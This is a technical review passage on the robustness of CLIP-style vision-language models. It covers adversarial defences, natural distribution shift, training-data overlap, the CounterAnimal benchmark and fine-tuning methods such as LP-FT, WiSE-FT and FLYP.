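Making a model resistant to pixel changes may make it less robust in other ways. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models, including three standard CLIP models and six adversarially robust ones (four FARE, two TeCoA). The robust models averaged 34.2% on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects carrying a misleading written label, such as a cat with a sticker reading "dog". Standard CLIP did better on both, although the two groups had comparable accuracy on ImageNet.

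Jia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning against synthetic attacks can make a model more vulnerable to natural variation. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they give one average for each group and do not say whether the groups contain the same architectures. Scores on ImageNet-A rise steeply with general accuracy, so a difference in model size could account for part of the gap. Equal ImageNet accuracy is also a weak control, because TeCoA at 2/255 raised ImageNet accuracy by more than five points while lowering the average on other datasets by 13.

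Schlarmann and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the same ViT-L for all their encoders. On ImageNet-R, the original CLIP scored 87.9%, FARE 85.5% after training at 2/255 and 80.2% at 4/255, and TeCoA 74.3% at 4/255. On sketches, the original CLIP and the FARE model trained at 2/255 both scored about 60%. Adversarial training can therefore lower accuracy under natural shift, but the drop depends on the method and the attack limit and can be small. The audit covered only a few CLIP models after brief fine-tuning, so its result may not hold for models trained on attacked images at scale.

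### Dithering as a defence for DINOv2

A defence can also leave the encoder unchanged and alter the image before encoding. Belousov and colleagues use Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique. It goes through the image row by row, rounds each colour value to one of a few allowed levels, and spreads the rounding error to neighbouring unprocessed pixels. With three levels, the allowed values are about 127 brightness steps apart, while the attack changes each value by at most three steps. The rounding is meant to disrupt the attack's pattern but preserve the visible scene. A blur then smooths out the dots produced by dithering.

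The tests used the small DINOv2 encoder on PascalVOC at 3/255. The attacks were PGD and SIA, which averages its gradients over randomly resized, rotated and noisy versions of the image so that the change survives processing. The "informed" column shows results against an SIA attacker who knows about the dithering. All figures are accuracies (%).

| Processing | Clean | PGD | SIA | SIA, informed |
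|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – |
| Blur only | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.7 | 87.8 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 77.3 |

Belousov and colleagues conclude that the defence remains effective against an attacker who adapts to it, but their informed attack, as they describe it, models the rounding and leaves out the blur. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a standard workaround and passes the gradient through that step as if the rounding had not happened. A blur is a weighted average of nearby pixels, so an attacker could easily include it by treating blur and encoder as a single network. Blur alone keeps 67.4% accuracy in the informed test, which is hard to believe of a defence so simple to differentiate. The 77.3% for dithering with blur is probably too high for the same reason.

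The informed attack shows another sign of weakness. When it applied the rounding at every step, even the undefended encoder kept 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA. This failure does not determine the figures in the table, because Belousov and colleagues report the worst result over ten settings, half of which applied the rounding only at random steps. But it suggests that the rounding hindered the search, and that a better search might break the defence more often.

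## Why do language-image models hold up better under natural shifts?

Language-image models such as CLIP hold up better than ImageNet classifiers on new photographs, drawings and paintings mainly because they train on more varied images. Models trained on the same images are about equally robust whether they learn from captions or class labels. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use hundreds of millions of web images that nobody has sorted into classes.

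The size of the advantage depends on the test. CLIP loses most of its advantage on drawings if its training set contains almost no drawings. On one collection of animal photographs, ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP.

### The original comparison

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model, a ViT-L, with a supervised ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy. The table shows accuracy (%).

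| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

Because the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, the differences directly measure effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' fitted line predicts 64.4% for any model with an ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%. The ResNet is almost exactly on that line, and CLIP is 5.7 points above it. The ImageNet-A result exaggerates CLIP's lead, because ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the ResNet-50 used to filter that test's images.

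Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift across seven natural-shift test sets, two of them made from video. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, explains this with a "cheating hypothesis", which holds that models trained on ImageNet may score well on it by fitting patterns specific to that dataset, whereas zero-shot CLIP was not optimised for it. In support, the post reports that fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there by almost 10 points but did not improve its average accuracy on the shifted sets.

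Radford and colleagues cautioned that a zero-shot model can still exploit misleading patterns that appear in both its web training images and the test images. They could not tell from their comparison whether CLIP's robustness came from skipping ImageNet training, from its larger and more varied set of images, or from the captions.

### Captions and labels on the same images

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training images, where the images came from, captions during training, text prompts during testing, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had largely ruled out the number of images. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy, but the model stays on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift, so its effective robustness does not change.

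Testing the effect of captions requires images that have both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, so Fang and colleagues could recover the original text:

1. Take the web addresses in an older ImageNet release and keep the Flickr photographs that belong to the standard 1,000 classes.
2. Remove photographs that are not in the standard training set.
3. Download each photograph's title, description and tags.
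4. Train a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the photographs and their text.
5. Train the same image encoder, with a linear layer on top, on the same photographs and their class labels.

The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 photographs, and the text for 94% of them contains the name of the class. On most shifts, models trained with text and models trained with labels followed roughly the same line, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

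The text did affect ordinary accuracy. With the full Flickr text as captions, the CLIP model reached 31.5% on ImageNet. When Fang and colleagues replaced the text with template sentences such as "A photo of a {label}", it reached 50.5%, slightly more than the ordinary classifier's 48.7%. Matching images to class names therefore worked about as well as classification, and the extra words in the Flickr text mostly hurt accuracy.

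This experiment could have missed a benefit of captions because all the models were weak. The one trained on the full text classified only 2.7% of sketches correctly. Fang and colleagues therefore also used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They started with a SimCLR encoder trained on the images alone. Then they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images that matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the encoder on these as an ordinary classifier.

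| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two models had similar effective robustness, although the second had no text encoder and used labels for only 11% of the images. Its labels came from captions, so the experiment does not remove language completely. It shows that models trained on the same images can reach similar robustness with class names alone or with whole sentences.

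*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* shows that the effective robustness of CLIP-like models shrinks when the baseline includes accuracy on web images as well as on ImageNet. Part of CLIP's apparent gain therefore comes from the choice of baseline.

### Prompts, labels and architecture

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of prompts by running more than a hundred experiments on a trained CLIP model. They varied the template sentences, the class names and the number of synonyms, and also surrounded the class name with random words. Some of these changes increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate.

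Some prompts seemed to help because effective robustness can appear to rise when a model merely becomes less accurate. Suppose a model on the baseline used earlier in this report has 80% accuracy on ordinary images and 60% under shift. If random guesses replace half of its answers, its accuracies fall to about 40% and 30%. The baseline for a model with 40% ordinary accuracy is only 20%, so this less accurate model appears to have gained ten points of effective robustness. Those prompts did no better than this kind of random guessing.

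Geirhos and colleagues looked for the source of CLIP's high accuracy on their benchmark, model-vs-human. One possible explanation was that CLIP's labels are better than ImageNet's, since a single ImageNet label can be wrong or ignore most of the picture. But a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images labeled by CLIP gained no robustness, so CLIP's labels were evidently not the source. The Proteus encoders, however, became robust by imitating DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs alone. Training a network to imitate a model's internal representation may therefore transfer more robustness than training it on the model's choice of class.

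Geirhos and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder, and it did poorly. This need not contradict Radford and colleagues' finding that architecture and size do not affect CLIP's robustness. Radford and colleagues measured effective robustness on natural shifts, while Geirhos and colleagues measured plain accuracy on images that were mostly artificially degraded. A smaller CLIP model can be less accurate on every test and still lie well above the baseline. The poor result does show that language-image training does not produce high accuracy on degraded images with every encoder.

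### Different web sources give different robustness

If the images are what matters, two CLIP models trained the same way on different web images should have different strengths. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists accuracies (%) for two such models, both with a ViT-B/32 encoder and trained on about 400 million image-text pairs.

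| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private dataset | 63.4 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 31.4 | 44.1 |
| LAION-400M | 62.9 | 49.4 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 43.9 |

The LAION and OpenAI models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the LAION model is 7 points better on sketches and the OpenAI model is 10 points better on difficult photographs. They have the same objective and architecture and were trained on about the same number of images, so the content of the two datasets is the most likely cause of these differences.

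In 2022, Thao Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP on several web sources, alone and in combination. Training on a mix of two sources gave an effective robustness between those from training on each source alone. Adding images from a worse source can therefore reduce a model's effective robustness.

Language-image training does not guarantee robustness either. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) includes zero-shot CLIP models that are not robust, and looks for something in the representation that distinguishes them from the robust ones. It measures the kurtosis of the activations, which is high when a few features are far stronger than the rest:

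$$\text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

Here *a* is the activation of a feature, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Non-robust models, whether supervised or zero-shot CLIP, had values of about 3, while robust CLIP models had a few unusually strong "outlier features". Both kurtosis and robustness fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet. This is only a correlation, so the outlier features may be a by-product of whatever makes a model robust.

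### Has CLIP already seen the test images?

Another explanation is that the training data from the web contains the test images, or pictures very like them. LAION-400M has near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, whereas ImageNet's training set has near-duplicates of only 0.04%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close match in LAION, compared with up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

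To see how much this matters, they made LAION as unlike the test images as ImageNet is. Let $s(t, x)$ be the similarity between a test image *t* and a training image *x*. They removed *x* from LAION if, for any test image,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x')$$

No remaining web image resembles a test sketch more closely than the closest ImageNet photograph does. The researchers started from 200 million deduplicated LAION images, added the ImageNet training photographs to every version of the dataset, and trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each. The table shows accuracy (%).

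| Training set | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 |
| without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 |
| without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 |
| without images close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 |

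Removing the training images close to those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test would score about 14% on the sketches, around 30 points lower. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's lead on this test.

The similarity scores come from a CLIP encoder, so images count as similar only if that encoder represents them similarly. A more serious limit is that the method removes a sketch of a dog if it closely resembles a test sketch, but leaves in millions of other drawings. CLIP could still have learned what drawings look like in general from sketches of cats and what dogs look like from photographs, then combined the two to recognize sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and doubted that anyone could separate sketches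 from other images cleanly enough to test it.

### Training without drawings

The same group managed to do so a year later. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorted web images into photographs and renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures:

1. Label 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The ambiguous class includes collages and images that are mostly text.
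2. Train classifiers on most of these labels.
3. Set the classifiers' thresholds so that 98% of the images they accept belong to the intended class, even though this rejects many suitable images.
4. Apply them to the 200 million LAION images. This gave LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions.
5. Clean the test sets in the same way, since several had at least 5% of images of the wrong kind.

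The classifiers showed that the earlier experiment had left most of the renditions in place. Even with close matches to all six test sets removed, at least 6.4% of the training images were renditions, compared with 0.4% in ImageNet's training set.

The next table compares the results on the cleaned test sets of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each. "Photographs" is the average over five test sets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and "renditions" is the average over seven.

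| Training images | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| photographs with 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| photographs with 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On most rendition tests, models trained without renditions were about 40% as accurate as models trained on random LAION images. This ratio changed little for training sets between 4 and 57 million images, which suggests that collecting more photographs would not close the gap. Training on many photographs does reduce the number of renditions a CLIP model needs to reach a given accuracy, so photographs help it recognize renditions, though far less than renditions do.

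Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training only creates an illusion of generalisation to new domains. Their results mostly support this for renditions but count against it for new photographs. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, CLIP models trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as those trained on all of LAION. Web photographs may include many more angles, settings and lighting conditions than ImageNet's do, which would make these test sets more familiar to the models as well. But nobody has yet removed unusual angles or settings from a web dataset the way this study removed drawings.

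CLIP's lead over ImageNet models therefore has at least two sources. Training on sketches and renditions largely explains its lead on those kinds of pictures. Its lead on difficult photographs comes from some other property of the web images, though which one is not clear from these experiments.

### Could the loss itself help?

Yihao Xue and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the contrastive loss can make language-image models more robust, and supported this with a mathematical analysis. The first mechanism they describe is contrast within a class, which resembles Shi and colleagues' argument for contrastive training on images alone. A supervised network can recognise cows by the pasture, but CLIP has to match each cow photograph with its own caption, so it also has to tell cow photographs apart.

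Suppose a batch contains four photographs of cows, all in pastures. An encoder that represents only the pasture gives every photograph the same similarity to every caption, so the contrastive loss is log 4, or about 1.39. To lower it, the encoder has to represent the features that distinguish captions such as "a calf lying down" and "a brown cow facing the camera". Some of these features will still be useful when the cow is on a beach.

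The second mechanism is sharing between classes. If captions of dogs, tractors and picnics also mention grass, the model can learn to represent grass separately from cows. Both mechanisms depend on captions that mention such details. If all four captions in the example were just "a cow", no encoder could lower the loss below 1.39.

This dependence could explain why Fang and colleagues saw no benefit from captions, since Flickr text may lack the details the theory requires. Santurkar and colleagues found that CLIP learned more from COCO's descriptive captions, but they tested transfer to other tasks rather than robustness to shift.

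The direct evidence for the theory is weaker than its mathematics. In one of the supporting experiments, Xue and colleagues trained on embeddings from an existing CLIP model, whose original training may have already separated cows from pastures. The result can show that the loss makes good use of such features, but not that it would learn them from pixels. A better test would train separate models on the same varied images, paired with descriptive captions, Flickr text or labels, and compare their accuracy under natural shift.

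*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reaches the opposite theoretical conclusion, that CLIP's objective offers no additional robustness over supervised training. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on datasets with artificial misleading cues, and the results agreed with their analysis. Both theories can be correct under their own assumptions about what captions mention. The experiments on matched images support Wang and colleagues' conclusion for the captions that people write on the web.

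### Tests on which CLIP does worse

In 2023, Kirill Vishniakov and colleagues compared supervised and CLIP-trained versions of a vision transformer and a modern convolutional network, and the supervised models were more accurate on most of the robustness tests. This is consistent with the original CLIP result, which was about effective robustness. The supervised models had trained on ImageNet's classes and were much more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which also raises accuracy on tests derived from ImageNet. Effective robustness subtracts that advantage. Someone choosing a model for ImageNet-like classes may reasonably care more about which model makes fewer errors than about effective robustness.

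Some of CLIP's weaknesses come from its use of language. *From What to How* (2025) breaks CLIP's representation into components and looks for those that raise the score of an ImageNet class more than expected. Inspecting them by hand revealed over 220 failures of four kinds:

- Ambiguous names, such as "crane".
- Compound names, such as "Egyptian cat", where part of the name can attract unrelated images.
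- Written text in the image.
- Misleading visual correlations.

The paper then measures how often a model scores an image of the class higher than a distractor. CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual correlations, but much less robust to ambiguous names and written text. Larger CLIP models did better, and more detailed prompts helped, especially against written text. Ambiguous names don't affect a model trained on numbered labels, because it doesn't take names as input. These errors are among the clearest effects of the language-image objective, as opposed to its data.

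### CounterAnimal

Most natural-shift tests are hard for ImageNet models because their makers had the weaknesses of ImageNet models in mind. Wang and colleagues built a test around CLIP's weaknesses instead, and called it CounterAnimal:

1. Collect 300 to 800 recent photographs of each of many ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations.
2. Remove unclear photographs by hand and label the background of the rest, for example as snow, grass, water or sky.
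3. Classify them with a zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M.
4. Keep the animals for which accuracy differs by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the best background form the easy group, and those with the worst form the hard group.

The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. CLIP recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

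The table shows results for several CLIP models. The last column is the odds of a correct answer on hard photographs divided by the odds on easy ones, calculated here from the published accuracies. A value of 1 would mean the model is equally accurate on both.

| Encoder | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 0.29 |
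| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | 0.37 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 0.48 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 0.40 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 0.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 0.42 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 0.47 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 0.48 |

The first model has the largest drop partly because Wang and colleagues used it to choose the photographs. But every other CLIP model they tested also lost at least 9 points, so the test captures weaknesses that CLIP models share.

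ImageNet models were less affected, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these models are more robust to the misleading cues. This ranking is hard to generalise because CounterAnimal was built from CLIP's errors, just as ImageNet-A was built from ResNet-50's, and a model will usually look worst on a test made from its own errors. The test does show that CLIP learns some misleading correlations from web training, which justifies Radford and colleagues' warning about patterns shared between web images and test images.

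Wang and colleagues also report that larger encoders and carefully filtered data make CLIP more robust, but that adding more web data does not reliably help. The drops in accuracy, measured in percentage points, support this, but the odds ratios show a much weaker trend. With OpenAI's data, the ViT-L/14 drops by fewer points than the ViT-B/16, yet its odds of a correct answer fall by a larger factor. A more accurate model makes fewer errors on both groups of images, which by itself shrinks the gap in points between them. Larger models are clearly better at recognising animals on unusual backgrounds, but it is less clear that they depend less on the background.

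### Is the background really to blame?

The easy and hard photographs may differ in more than their backgrounds. A flamingo in the sky is flying, for example, so its pose differs from that of a flamingo standing in water. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue in *Concept Regions Matter* that such differences, rather than backgrounds, explain most of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal.

Their method groups similar patches of an image into regions, then hides one region at a time and records how far the similarity between the image and the predicted class falls. If the regions that cause the largest drops overlap mainly with the background, they count the error as background-driven. If those regions are mainly on the animal, they use the language model GPT-4o to decide whether the model confused similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

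A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones. Taken at face value, these figures mean that background errors rose from about 2.0% of all easy photographs to 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. About 60% of the errors were confusions between similar classes.

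But the two explanations can overlap, because the background can determine which of two similar classes a model picks without being the main evidence for either. Suppose CLIP labels a polar bear on grass as a brown bear but would have given the right answer on snow. The most important region may well be the bear, so the method would record a confusion between similar animals.

Agarwal and colleagues' own dataset, COVAR, suggests that this happens often. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 different backgrounds. The same CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, to about 52%. Roughly half of the errors on the edited images therefore appeared only after the background changed, yet the method classed just 15.6% of the errors as background-driven. Flaws in the edited images or very implausible settings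 may have caused some of the extra errors, but the method probably still misses many errors to which the background contributed.

COVAR gives stronger evidence that scale and viewpoint matter. After changing the backgrounds, Agarwal and colleagues also changed the object's size or viewing angle. The table shows accuracy (%) and, in brackets, the share of errors that their method attributes to the background.

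| Encoder | Training data | New backgrounds | New backgrounds and viewpoint | New backgrounds and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2 (15.6) | 26.1 (16.8) | 25.0 (33.9) |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 (17.1) | 26.7 (16.7) | 28.3 (30.1) |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 (17.8) | 34.2 (19.6) | 33.5 (32.7) |
| ViT-H/14, larger input | DFN-5B | 65.2 (15.9) | 36.7 (16.8) | 39.3 (30.4) |

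Either change roughly halves the accuracy of the smaller models and costs the largest ones over 25 points. Changing the object's size also roughly doubles the share of errors caused by the background, presumably because a small object gives the model less information than the scene around it.

This interaction makes other background experiments harder to interpret. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to cut objects out of their surroundings before classifying them, and accuracy improved on all five background tests they tried, including CounterAnimal. One version of their method replaces the background with grey, then crops and enlarges the image around the object. The improvement could therefore come from removing a misleading background, making the object bigger, or both. One of their ways of choosing the object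 also uses the correct label, so its results show what is possible when the model finds the right object but overstate what it would achieve without the label.

The 18 models tested on COVAR were all trained on images with text, so their results don't show whether a supervised network would handle small objects or unusual angles better. On ObjectNet, which also varies background, rotation and viewpoint but uses real photographs, CLIP scored almost 40 points higher than a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy.

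## How much robustness survives adaptation to a task?

CLIP's lead on unfamiliar images comes mostly from zero-shot classification. People with labelled images for a task usually want to train on them, which tends to raise CLIP's accuracy on the task but shrink that lead. Fitting a linear classifier reduces accuracy under distribution shift only a little. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole encoder reduces it more, and careless fine-tuning on a small dataset can ruin the model.

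Adaptation usually replaces CLIP's loss with cross-entropy on the labels of one dataset. The model can lower this loss using any feature that separates the classes in those images, and nothing in the loss preserves what CLIP learned about drawings or unusual viewpoints.

### Fitting a classifier to CLIP

Radford and colleagues froze their best CLIP encoder and fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet's training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven natural-shift test sets fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A, and hardly changed on the two video sets. It improved noticeably only on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's collection process. Most of what the classifier learned was therefore specific to images collected the way ImageNet's were.

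Fitting CLIP almost eliminated its effective robustness, even though its accuracy under shift barely changed. A standard model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet should do much better on shifted images than one with 76%, but fitting CLIP did not bring that improvement. The encoder was frozen, so the whole change came from the new classifier.

Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 labelled images per class. Their robustness advantage over ordinary ImageNet models shrank as the number of labels grew, and was mostly gone with the full training set. Zero-shot CLIP was also more robust than a few-shot classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy, so higher accuracy alone does not explain the loss of robustness.

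### How fine-tuning distorts features

Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain the resulting damage with a simplified network. A linear encoder *B* turns the input *x* into features, and a linear head *v* turns the features into an output. For one training example with correct output *y*, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the encoder is

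$$\nabla_B\,(y - v^\top Bx)^2 = -2\,(y - v^\top Bx)\,v\,x^\top$$

The factor $x^\top$ means that training changes the encoder only in directions that occur in the training images. The error in brackets sets the size of the change, and it is large when a new head starts with random weights. The encoder then shifts to compensate for the head's errors, but only for inputs similar to the training images.

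Suppose each input has two numbers, and the correct output is their sum. The pre-trained encoder already computes the sum, with a weight of 1 on each number, so the ideal head is 1. In every training example, the second number is zero. The table shows the result of training in very small steps from three starting heads. The correct output is 1 in each of the last two columns.

| Starting head | Final head | Final encoder weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
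|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 and 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 and 1 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly, but only the one that started with the right head handles the unfamiliar input. This suggests a remedy called LP-FT, which fits the head on the frozen encoder and then fine-tunes everything. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT avoids the distortion if the pre-trained features are perfect. A linear probe would have been enough in that case, so the support for using LP-FT in practice comes from experiments.

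They tested ten distribution shifts, using encoders trained with CLIP or with the contrastive method MoCo. The table shows average accuracy (%).

| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely resemble the training data. Stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using the shifted test data, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for the linear probe. The linear probe's advantage depends on good pretrained features. With an older and weaker MoCo encoder, fine-tuning did better on shifted animal photographs, by 71% to 66%.

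Direct measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On the animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The unfamiliar features moved less, as predicted, but only by about 11%, whereas in the simplified network the unfamiliar direction does not move at all. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001, which is better evidence that a good head protects the encoder.

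A randomly initialized head can't fully explain why fine-tuning CLIP reduces its accuracy under distribution shift. The next two sets of results show that accuracy still falls when fine-tuning starts from CLIP's text vectors, which already form a reasonable classifier.

### Averaging the old and new weights

WiSE-FT, from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tunes CLIP in the ordinary way and then averages every weight with its original value:

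$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

This is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. The table shows accuracy (%) for a CLIP ViT-L.

| Model | ImageNet | Average under shift | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 77.7 | 69.1 | 89.0 | 60.9 |
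| Linear classifier | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 67.2 | 85.3 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 57.9 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 71.1 | 89.4 | 64.7 |

Fine-tuning the encoder raised accuracy on ImageNet by one point compared with a linear classifier, but lowered it by four points under distribution shift. The averaged model is more accurate than either of the two models it combines on all six test sets, and takes no extra compute to run.

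This result is surprising because averaging two networks trained from different random starts gives a network that performs no better than chance. Here, one network started from the other, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues could not fully explain why. The reason is clearer for a linear classifier, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the class scores. The zero-shot classifier tends to be more confident on shifted images, and the fitted one on ImageNet. If the zero-shot model scores a sketch 5 for dog and 1 for cat, and the fitted model scores it 2 and 3, the averages are 3.5 for dog and 2 for cat, so the answer is dog.

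Averaging also makes the choice of fine-tuning settings less risky. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points, which someone testing only on ImageNet would not notice.

The benefit may be smaller for smaller models. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/16 lowered its accuracy from 77.6% to 65.6% on ImageNet-R and from 50.1% to 36.6% on ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT recovered most of this, reaching 75.1% and 47.6%, but stayed below the zero-shot model on both. Under adversarial attack, accuracy was at or near zero before and after every kind of fine-tuning listed.

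### Fine-tuning with the original loss

Another remedy is to keep CLIP's training objective during fine-tuning. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduced FLYP, which turns each label into a short text, such as "a photo of a lemon", and continues CLIP's contrastive training on the resulting image-text pairs. The formula is CLIP's, except that each $y_i$ is now the vector of a label's text instead of a caption's. Training updates both the image and text encoders. Goyal and colleagues compared FLYP with other methods on a CLIP ViT-B/16, using the text vectors as the starting head for ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy (%) on ImageNet and on average over the same five shifts, with and without weight averaging.

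| Method | ImageNet | Under shift | ImageNet, averaged | Under shift, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | – | – |
| Linear classifier | 79.9 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Cross-entropy fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

FLYP is 5.4 points better under shift than cross-entropy fine-tuning, but no better than LP-FT unless both use weight averaging. Its lead over LP-FT under shift is also only about one point on both satellite images and wildlife photographs from new cameras.

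The loss function does seem to matter. When Goyal and colleagues kept the text head and trained both encoders, but switched from the contrastive loss to cross-entropy, results on ImageNet were much worse. If a batch contains two images of lemons, the contrastive loss treats each one's text as wrong for the other. Yet removing these false mismatches lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a two-class set of tissue images, where they are very common. Goyal and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning should match pre-training exactly, though they have no explanation why.

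### With only a few labelled images

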